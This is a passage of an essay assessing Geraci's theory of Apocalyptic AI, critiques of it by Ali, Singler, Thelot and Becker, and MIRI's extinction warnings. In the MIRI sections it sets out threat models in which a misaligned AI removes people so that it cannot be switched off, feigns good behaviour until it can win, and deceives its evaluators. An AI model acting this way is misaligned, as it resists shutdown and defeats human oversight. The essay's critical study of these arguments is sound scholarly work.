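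Singularity University, a private school that Kurzweil helped to found at a NASA research park in California, is probably Geraci's clearest example of influence. Google and several entrepreneurs funded it, and Kurzweil's books served as textbooks. More than 1,200 people applied for the 40 places on its first graduate programme. The school would not have existed without Kurzweil's ideas, so their influence is hard to deny. The number of applicants is weaker evidence that people believed those ideas, because the nine-week programme also covered medicine, energy, law and finance. It also offered contact with investors and executives, which may have attracted many applicants more than the prospect of living forever.

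### Chidester's definition of religion

Geraci also argues that Apocalyptic AI has helped to create a religious movement. Transhumanist groups took up the ideas of Moravec and Kurzweil, though most call themselves philosophical or scientific. Geraci calls them religious because they fit a definition by David Chidester, a historian of religions, who describes religion as "the negotiation of what it means to be human" in relation to the superhuman and the subhuman. People work out what a human being is by comparing humans with what they place above and below them, such as gods and animals. For transhumanists, the superhuman is a state that people might reach through technology.

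"Authentic fake" is Chidester's term for practices that are fraudulent but still do real religious work, such as giving people a sense of transcendence, a purpose and a community. Geraci calls the Apocalyptic AI strand of transhumanism a clear case. But in the same article he praises the "intellectual honesty" of the authors' spiritual claims, which fits badly with the word "fraudulent".

The definition is too broad to prove much. A judge deciding whether a chimpanzee can have legal rights is negotiating what it means to be human, and so is a screenwriter inventing a superhero. The definition would also cover almost any serious discussion of machines more intelligent than people, including an argument that such machines are impossible. If so, transhumanism counts as religious because of its subject, regardless of what its members do.

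Chidester's list of the kinds of religious work is a better test, because only some groups do that work. A transhumanist society that holds meetings and gives its members a purpose might pass, but someone who only reads *The Singularity Is Near* alone probably would not.

In a 2020 article, Geraci reports the doubts of Boris Rähme, who would rather call transhumanism an ideology because he thinks it is no more a science than a religion. Geraci keeps Chidester's definition of religion in a footnote, but his main reply is about what transhumanists promise. He argues that if the word "religion" has any coherent meaning, then promises of "godlike" machines and immortal minds are religious. In the same article he warns scholars against treating belief as the centre of religious life, even though Apocalyptic AI, as he describes it, consists mostly of beliefs.

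The inheritance argument does not depend on this dispute. Geraci says nearly all these authors reject the God of the Bible, but an atheist can adopt a Christian story without practising a religion.

### Race and the missing enemy

Syed Mustafa Ali, who teaches computing at the Open University in Britain, criticizes Geraci's use of Chidester for a different reason. Ali points out that Geraci quotes Chidester's definition, which refers to the human and the subhuman, without asking whom Europeans have treated as subhuman.

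In the 2006 essay, Geraci wrote that the body in Apocalyptic AI is purified of its humanness. Ali replies that a human body has skin, and that skin is one of the main markers of race. By leaving race out, Ali argues, Geraci makes the hopes of a mostly white, male and Western group look like everyone's, as when he writes of "our traditionally religious concerns". Ali found only two references to race in the works by Geraci that he consulted.

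Ali also says that Geraci leaves out Islam's role as the enemy in Western apocalyptic thought. Geraci discusses the Islamic world only as a source of ideas about alchemy and artificial humans. Ali's main example is Joachim of Fiore, a twelfth-century Italian monk who divided history into three ages matching the Trinity. Joachim identified Saladin, the Muslim ruler who took Jerusalem from the crusaders, as an Antichrist figure. Christopher Columbus later held views derived from Joachim's and saw himself as a messianic figure who would help free Jerusalem. Geraci cites Noble on technology's part in the war against the Antichrist but, unlike Noble, never says who the Antichrist was supposed to be.

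Joachim could support Geraci's argument, because he is one of the missing links between the ancient texts and the modern ones. The writer Erik Davis, whom Ali quotes, credits Joachim with preparing the way for modern ideas of progress by describing history as a process that surpasses itself. But if the ideas were inherited through Joachim, they also passed through the Crusades, which Geraci leaves out when he compares Revelation with robotics.

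Geraci accepted the criticism. In their introduction to the 2019 symposium where Ali's paper appeared, Geraci and Robinson call the paper a "powerful remonstrance" and say that it reveals the importance of critical race theory to their field, but they do not say how the theory of Apocalyptic AI should change.

The 2020 article takes this only a little further. Geraci's main proposal is that scholars stop sorting cases into types, such as conflict or harmony between religion and science, and instead treat religion, science and technology as heads of one hydra, which may pull together or against each other. He deals with Ali in two sentences, saying that he has tried to take such criticisms seriously and has "shifted" his approach. As an example, he cites a few pages of his book on South India, which came out in 2018, the year before Ali's paper.

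Geraci says more about colonialism elsewhere in the article, where he describes how colonisers granted the word "religion" to indigenous practices in peacetime and withdrew it when they wanted to justify expansion. But his restatement of Apocalyptic AI is still about mind and body, and does not mention race. He returns to empire in *Religion among Robots*, which begins from the statement that the study of religion "arose as a tool of empire" and applies the lesson to how people might one day accept intelligent machines.

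Beyond criticizing Geraci, Ali makes the more ambitious suggestion that Apocalyptic AI, together with talk of existential risk, is a strategy for keeping white people dominant. He uses the term "White Crisis" for times when non-white people challenge white dominance and white people respond with alarm. In his view, Europeans once ranked themselves as human and others as less than human, and now that others claim full humanity, transhumanism creates a new rank above human.

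Ali qualifies this heavily. He calls the strategy "perhaps merely rhetorical" and writes of "contribution rather than causation", since transhumanism has many sources. But a contribution is still a cause, because if White Crisis contributed, transhumanism would have been weaker or different without it. Ali gives little evidence for that.

Ali has good grounds for saying that the movement's members are mostly white, male and Western. But the same was broadly true of Western robotics, and according to Geraci, most of that field does not depend on these promises. Ali also doesn't quote any passage in which Moravec or Kurzweil expresses anxiety about race.

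The dates also do little to support Ali's argument. His examples of White Crisis come from the early twentieth century, the 1960s, and the years of Brexit and Donald Trump's first election. But Moravec first published on uploading in 1978, and the four main books appeared between 1988 and 2005. Ali could answer that the crisis never fully goes away, but a constant crisis cannot explain why these ideas appeared when they did.

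Enhancement technologies may still reach rich white people first and add to their advantages. That would be a good reason to worry about who gets to upload, but it would not explain why Moravec wanted to upload.

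## Extinction warnings, and whether a religious likeness counts against a forecast

Moravec and Kurzweil expected intelligent machines to rescue people from death, whereas Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares expect such machines to kill everyone. Their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) argues that building an artificial superintelligence, meaning AI that far surpasses people at every kind of mental work, "using anything remotely like current techniques" would lead to human extinction (quoted in Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*).

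Human extinction caused by AI would be an apocalypse in the popular sense. Geraci and Robinson observed in 2019 that many people already interpreted AI with the possible end of humanity in mind. But Geraci defined Apocalyptic AI by a promise of salvation, so it isn't obvious that his concept covers a warning of extinction.

### A catastrophe with no kingdom after it

The physical events that Yudkowsky and Soares fear are close to the ones Moravec welcomed. *The Problem*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that Yudkowsky co-founded, points out that transistors switch at least ten million times faster than neurons fire, and that the width of the birth canal limits the size of human brains. Moravec made the same kind of comparison. MIRI also expects machines to copy themselves so quickly that their waste heat could make the Earth uninhabitable within months.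 Moravec's "bubble of Mind" would also swallow the Earth, but he thought its people might carry on as simulations. MIRI expects the machines to care no more about people than builders care about the crabgrass on a construction site.

MIRI reaches this conclusion in four steps:

1. AI will not stop at human ability, because computers have usually gone far beyond people soon after matching them at a task.
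2. An AI that can finish long, difficult projects must keep pursuing an outcome when something gets in its way. The chess program Stockfish, for example, changes its plans constantly but never gives up on winning.
3. Developers cannot yet choose that outcome reliably. They train neural networks without understanding what goes on inside them, and training may instil a goal that only resembles the intended one. Evolution gave people a taste for sweet and fatty food, which once led them to good nutrition and now leads them to junk food.
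4. Almost any goal is easier to achieve with more resources and with nobody able to switch the machine off, so a sufficiently capable AI with the wrong goal would have reason to remove people.

Any of these steps could be wrong, but none depends on a divine plan or on contempt for the body. The warning is also conditional. Ethics Unwrapped, an ethics programme at the University of Texas, quotes the book's statement that "the situation is not hopeless", since people can still prevent superintelligence. In 4 Ezra, by contrast, God has fixed the times in advance. The warning is closer to the one in Jonah, where the prophet announces that Nineveh will be destroyed but God spares the city because its people repent.

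Yudkowsky and Soares hope for salvation too, though they do not predict it. In *But what about the benefits of smarter-than-human AI?*, an online supplement written with Soares, Yudkowsky says they would consider it "a great tragedy" if humanity never created minds smarter than its own. Yudkowsky spent several years trying to bring AI about as fast as possible, and both men still dream of "wonderful transhumanist futures". They advise people who are dying now to have their brains preserved, in the hope that later medicine can revive them. Kurzweil would object to little of this except delaying smarter-than-human AI.

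MIRI's policy has the same two sides. Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, propose an international halt so that a more mature field can eventually develop the technology safely. They think this might take decades, and *The Problem* suggests it could take several generations of researchers. Ancient apocalyptic believers expected a short period of suffering and then a permanent reward, whereas MIRI expects ruin soon unless governments act, and thinks most people now alive might never see the reward even if they do. Geraci's concept therefore describes much of the future that Yudkowsky and Soares want, but little of what they forecast.

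### Anxiety, prophecy and hype

The anthropologist Beth Singler covers both the promises and the warnings in *Existential Hope and Existential Despair in AI Apocalypticism and Transhumanism* (2019). She draws on fieldwork among transhumanists and groups concerned with superintelligence, and argues that anxiety underlies both the hope and the despair.

Singler's example of hope is a two-day conference of about 60 people in Britain. One speaker wanted to end unpleasant experience in all sentient beings, partly by altering people to be happier from birth. Singler reasons that someone with this ambition must be troubled by the world as it is.

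Her example of despair comes from LessWrong, an online forum that Yudkowsky founded. In 2010 a member called Roko suggested that a future superintelligence might punish simulated copies of people who knew it was possible but did not help build it. Yudkowsky banned the topic and said the post had caused "actual psychological damage" to some readers. Other members said the idea reminded them of the sin-punishing God they had heard about in Sunday school.

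Singler's theory explains why hope and dread appear in the same circles, and Yudkowsky's change of mind fits it well. But the theory would also fit almost anyone who works hard to prevent something bad, including an epidemiologist. Roko's AI is also a poor guide to the one Yudkowsky and Soares fear in their 2025 book, because Roko's judges people and condemns some of them to a kind of hell, while theirs would act without regard to what anyone had done.

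In February 2026, Thelot applied Geraci's 2008 article to "AI doomers". Thelot describes a story in six stages: a flawed present, a prophecy, a time of suffering, a moment when humanity may perish, a rescue and a utopia. In the AI version, people begin in imperfect bodies, with the promise that technology will free them. Jobs disappear, superintelligence threatens everyone, and a researcher saves humanity by solving the alignment problem, the problem of making an AI pursue the goals its makers intend.

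To get all six stages, Thelot has to combine the views of optimists, who predict an escape from the body and a utopia, with those of pessimists who disagree with them and warn of extinction. Thelot calls the cataclysm inevitable and necessary for paradise, but Yudkowsky and Soares think it is avoidable and that nothing good would follow it. They also don't expect a heroic researcher to save humanity. MIRI doubts that even a well-funded crash programme could identify a solution that wouldn't kill everyone, so it asks governments for a worldwide ban.

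The science writer Adam Becker's criticism is more political. In Religion News Service's *The grim satisfaction of AI doomsaying*, the religion scholar Russell Johnson reports Becker's view that people who predict destruction by superintelligence "serve the same interests" as people who expect it to solve every problem. Becker thinks *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* belongs to the same "fantasy of oversimplified technological salvation" that technology executives preach. Johnson also cites Emily Bender and Alex Hanna, who argue in *The AI Con* that some public warnings are a way to advertise AI's power and attract investment.

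This has some merit. Scher and colleagues note that Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, has called superintelligence probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence, and his company is trying to build it. But MIRI is a bad example of someone serving the industry, because AI companies would lose a great deal of money under the treaty that Scher and colleagues propose. The treaty would ban training runs above 10²⁴ arithmetic operations, a limit that some existing models exceed. It would also forbid anyone to keep more than 16 leading AI chips, or their equivalent, outside monitored buildings.

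Becker could answer that frightening books make AI look powerful, whatever their writers intend. That may well be true, but it is a claim about how readers react. Superintelligence could still be lethal even if warnings about it are excellent publicity for the industry.

### Geraci's later view

Discussing extinction in 2024, Geraci cited Yudkowsky for the worry that machines would not share human values. His own concern was that they would share those values "all too well" and pursue power and profit instead of a just world.

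Geraci's *Futureproofing Humanity* (2026) is about existential risk, the risk that humanity goes extinct or that its future is permanently ruined. According to its published description, the book examines futurists who claim that only extraordinary investment in technology can save humanity from dangers such as asteroids, nuclear war and AI, and who also hope to become immortal and travel to the stars. For them, the danger is a reason to build the technology that would also bring salvation. This view fits people who want to settle space as insurance against disaster better than it fits MIRI, which wants to stop the technology it fears.

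Geraci treats this story as a myth, but he doesn't mean that the dangers are imaginary. In *Future-Proofing Humanity and Building a Global Mind with Robert Geraci*, a 2026 interview on the podcast Hunger for Wholeness, he points to geological evidence of supervolcanoes and says that the Cold War made extinction part of ordinary public thinking. He wants to replace the present story, which he finds violent, with what the book's description calls "a responsible myth". His model is the *Epic of Gilgamesh*. He values the poem for its praise of human civilisation, which he considers imperfect but worth continuing, though many readers remember it for the king's quest for immortality.

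This is a sensible way to judge what people hope for, but it does little to help a government decide whether a particular AI is safe to build.

### From likeness to falsehood

Thelot draws a practical conclusion from the parallels, namely that policymakers can worry less about the warnings, whose main interest is what they reveal about very old fears. The argument needs several premises to get there:

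1. The warnings resemble religious predictions of the end.
2. They do so because their authors took the idea from religion, or from the fears that also produce religion.
3. Ideas that arise in this way are usually false.
4. The warnings are therefore probably false, and policymakers can give them less weight.

Geraci does not argue that a forecast's likeness to religion counts against it. In 2010 he set aside the accuracy of the forecasts, and in 2024 he wrote that he neither supported nor rejected the old or the new promises of immortality.

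The first premise is easy to satisfy if the description is loose enough. In Thelot's own example of a secular rescue, scientists work out at the last second how to divert an asteroid. That story has a prophecy, a crisis and a rescue, even though the asteroid is real. Most warnings about a large danger that people might avert will have the same outline.

The second premise depends on confusing where an idea came from with why people now accept it. In 1931 Georges Lemaître, a Catholic priest, proposed that the universe began from a "primeval atom". Some physicists disliked the theory partly because it sounded like Genesis. That resemblance stopped mattering after astronomers found the faint microwave radiation left over from the early universe.

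The origin of a belief matters when the believer has no other grounds for it. Suppose someone expects the Singularity in 2045 only because they grew up waiting for the Second Coming, and would expect it whatever happened to computers. Their belief is no evidence about 2045, although it could still turn out to be true. But Moravec offered price data and MIRI offers an argument about how training works, so a critic has to address those. In *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*, a review of Yudkowsky and Soares's book, Kraus (2025) is at least right to look for the weakness in the argument itself.

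Thelot can support the third premise with a Wikipedia list of more than 200 predicted dates for the end of the world. The list is good evidence against working out dates from scripture, but much weaker evidence about extinction in general. Nobody would be left to record a correct prediction of extinction, so survivors would find only failures however dangerous the world was. The premise also assumes that the religious expectations are false, which a Christian reader has no reason to grant.

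The likeness to religion is more useful as a reason to look for particular mistakes. In the interview *Why AI Can't Escape Religion* (Brickell), Singler says that people who dismiss religion lose a "chance for self-reflection" about AI. At least three checks seem worth making.

Readers can check a forecast for wishful thinking. Kurzweil was born in 1948, so he would be 81 in 2029 and 97 in 2045. His dates would give him a reasonable chance of living long enough to upload his mind, so it makes sense to compare them with estimates from people who don't want to upload. Pessimists have different temptations. Johnson, borrowing from the philosopher Jerry Walls, describes the "grim satisfaction" that some Christians feel when events seem to confirm their predictions. Someone who has warned about AI for twenty years could easily feel it too.

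Another check is whether a forecast is more confident than the evidence supports. MIRI's research leaders put the chance of extinction above 90 percent unless governments respond aggressively. Scher and colleagues cite a 2023 survey of researchers at leading AI conferences, in which 38 percent gave at least a 10 percent chance of an extremely bad outcome if AI surpasses people at everything. MIRI may have understood something that most of the field has missed, but it needs very strong arguments to justify a gap that large. A much lower estimate would be enough to support caution, since Scher and colleagues argue that even a 10 percent chance would be unacceptable.

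The third check is whether anything could count against the belief. MIRI expects a hostile superintelligence to behave well until it can win, so good behaviour would give little reassurance. This is a fair point about a clever opponent, but it also makes the theory harder to refute, much as believers can explain away a prophecy that seems to have failed. MIRI does make some claims that people can test earlier, such as its prediction that AI systems will become better at deceiving their evaluators. It also says it would be moderately surprised if AI more capable than any human were still two decades away.

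### The forecast in late 2026

Moravec and Kurzweil made several predictions at once, and these have fared very differently.

Moravec was close on hardware. He estimated that matching the brain would take 10¹⁴ instructions a second, and he expected cheap machines to reach that speed in the 2020s. A top gaming graphics card released in 2025 for about $2,000 performs roughly 10¹⁴ arithmetic operations a second. (An operation isn't exactly an instruction, but the estimate was too rough for the difference to matter much.) He was wrong about the order in which abilities would arrive. He expected reasoning to come last, after movement and handling objects, but programs could write essays and code before any robot could reliably tidy an unfamiliar kitchen.

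Kurzweil's claim that each generation of technology helps to build the next one faster also has better support than it did in 2001. Scher and colleagues report that some major technology companies say AI writes a substantial fraction of their code. They also cite independent experts whose median dates for AI that automates AI research itself run from 2028 to 2033. Such AI might produce far superhuman systems within months or a few years. The evaluator METR has published an independent assessment of the speed-up at Anthropic, a leading AI company, for October 2026. Still, writing much of a company's code is far less than doing Kurzweil's thousand years of research in one year.

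Kurzweil repeated his dates of 2029 and 2045 in *The Singularity Is Nearer* (2024). The 2029 date looks far more reasonable now than it did in 1999. MIRI, which dreads AI more capable than any human, says it would be uncomfortable ruling it out within a year or two, so wishful thinking cannot be the only reason for expecting it soon. The 2045 date is much weaker because it depends on people merging with their machines as well as on the machines themselves.

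Uploading has made the least progress. In 2024 the FlyWire project published a wiring diagram of an adult fruit fly's brain, which has about 140,000 neurons. A human brain has about 86 billion, some 600,000 times as many. A wiring diagram also leaves out much of what a working copy would need, such as how strongly each connection acts and how it changes with experience. Recent progress in AI does not show that uploading is near, because engineers built today's systems by training networks on enormous amounts of data, not by reverse-engineering the brain as Kurzweil had proposed. Even a perfect scan would not advance the dispute about pattern identity beyond where Moravec left it in 1986.

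The claim that superintelligence is inevitable was always doubtful, and the treaty proposal gives a concrete reason to reject it. Frontier AI needs thousands of expensive, specialised chips, which governments could track because the supply chain is concentrated. Scher and colleagues admit that the political will does not exist, and that better algorithms could make the limits ineffective. They also estimate that if the United States paused alone, a Chinese company would catch up in only about six months. Competition could therefore still make superintelligence almost certain. Elon Musk has indicated that he joined the race because he thought it would happen without him, and if enough people reason like this, they will make the prediction come true.

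Whether the outcome would be good is partly a question of values. Moravec thought people should be glad to have robot heirs, and no measurement could show that he was wrong. But the pleasant decades of retirement he predicted also depend on two factual assumptions. He expected that people could build obedience into the robots, which MIRI says nobody knows how to do, and that the companies' wealth would reach everyone.

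In another 2026 interview, Hunger for Wholeness' *Apocalyptic AI and the Stories Technology Tells with Robert Geraci*, Geraci says this second assumption surprised him more than uploading did when he first read Moravec. He could not see why the owner of such a company would hand over the shares. He is "on the fence" about superintelligence and finds universal abundance harder to believe in, because people haven't learned to share.

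Geraci has noticed a similar distrust among his students. He told Hunger for Wholeness that twenty years ago, all his students would have had a phone implanted and wired to their brains if it were safe and affordable. His current students think it is a terrible idea, partly because they don't trust the people who would be in charge of it.
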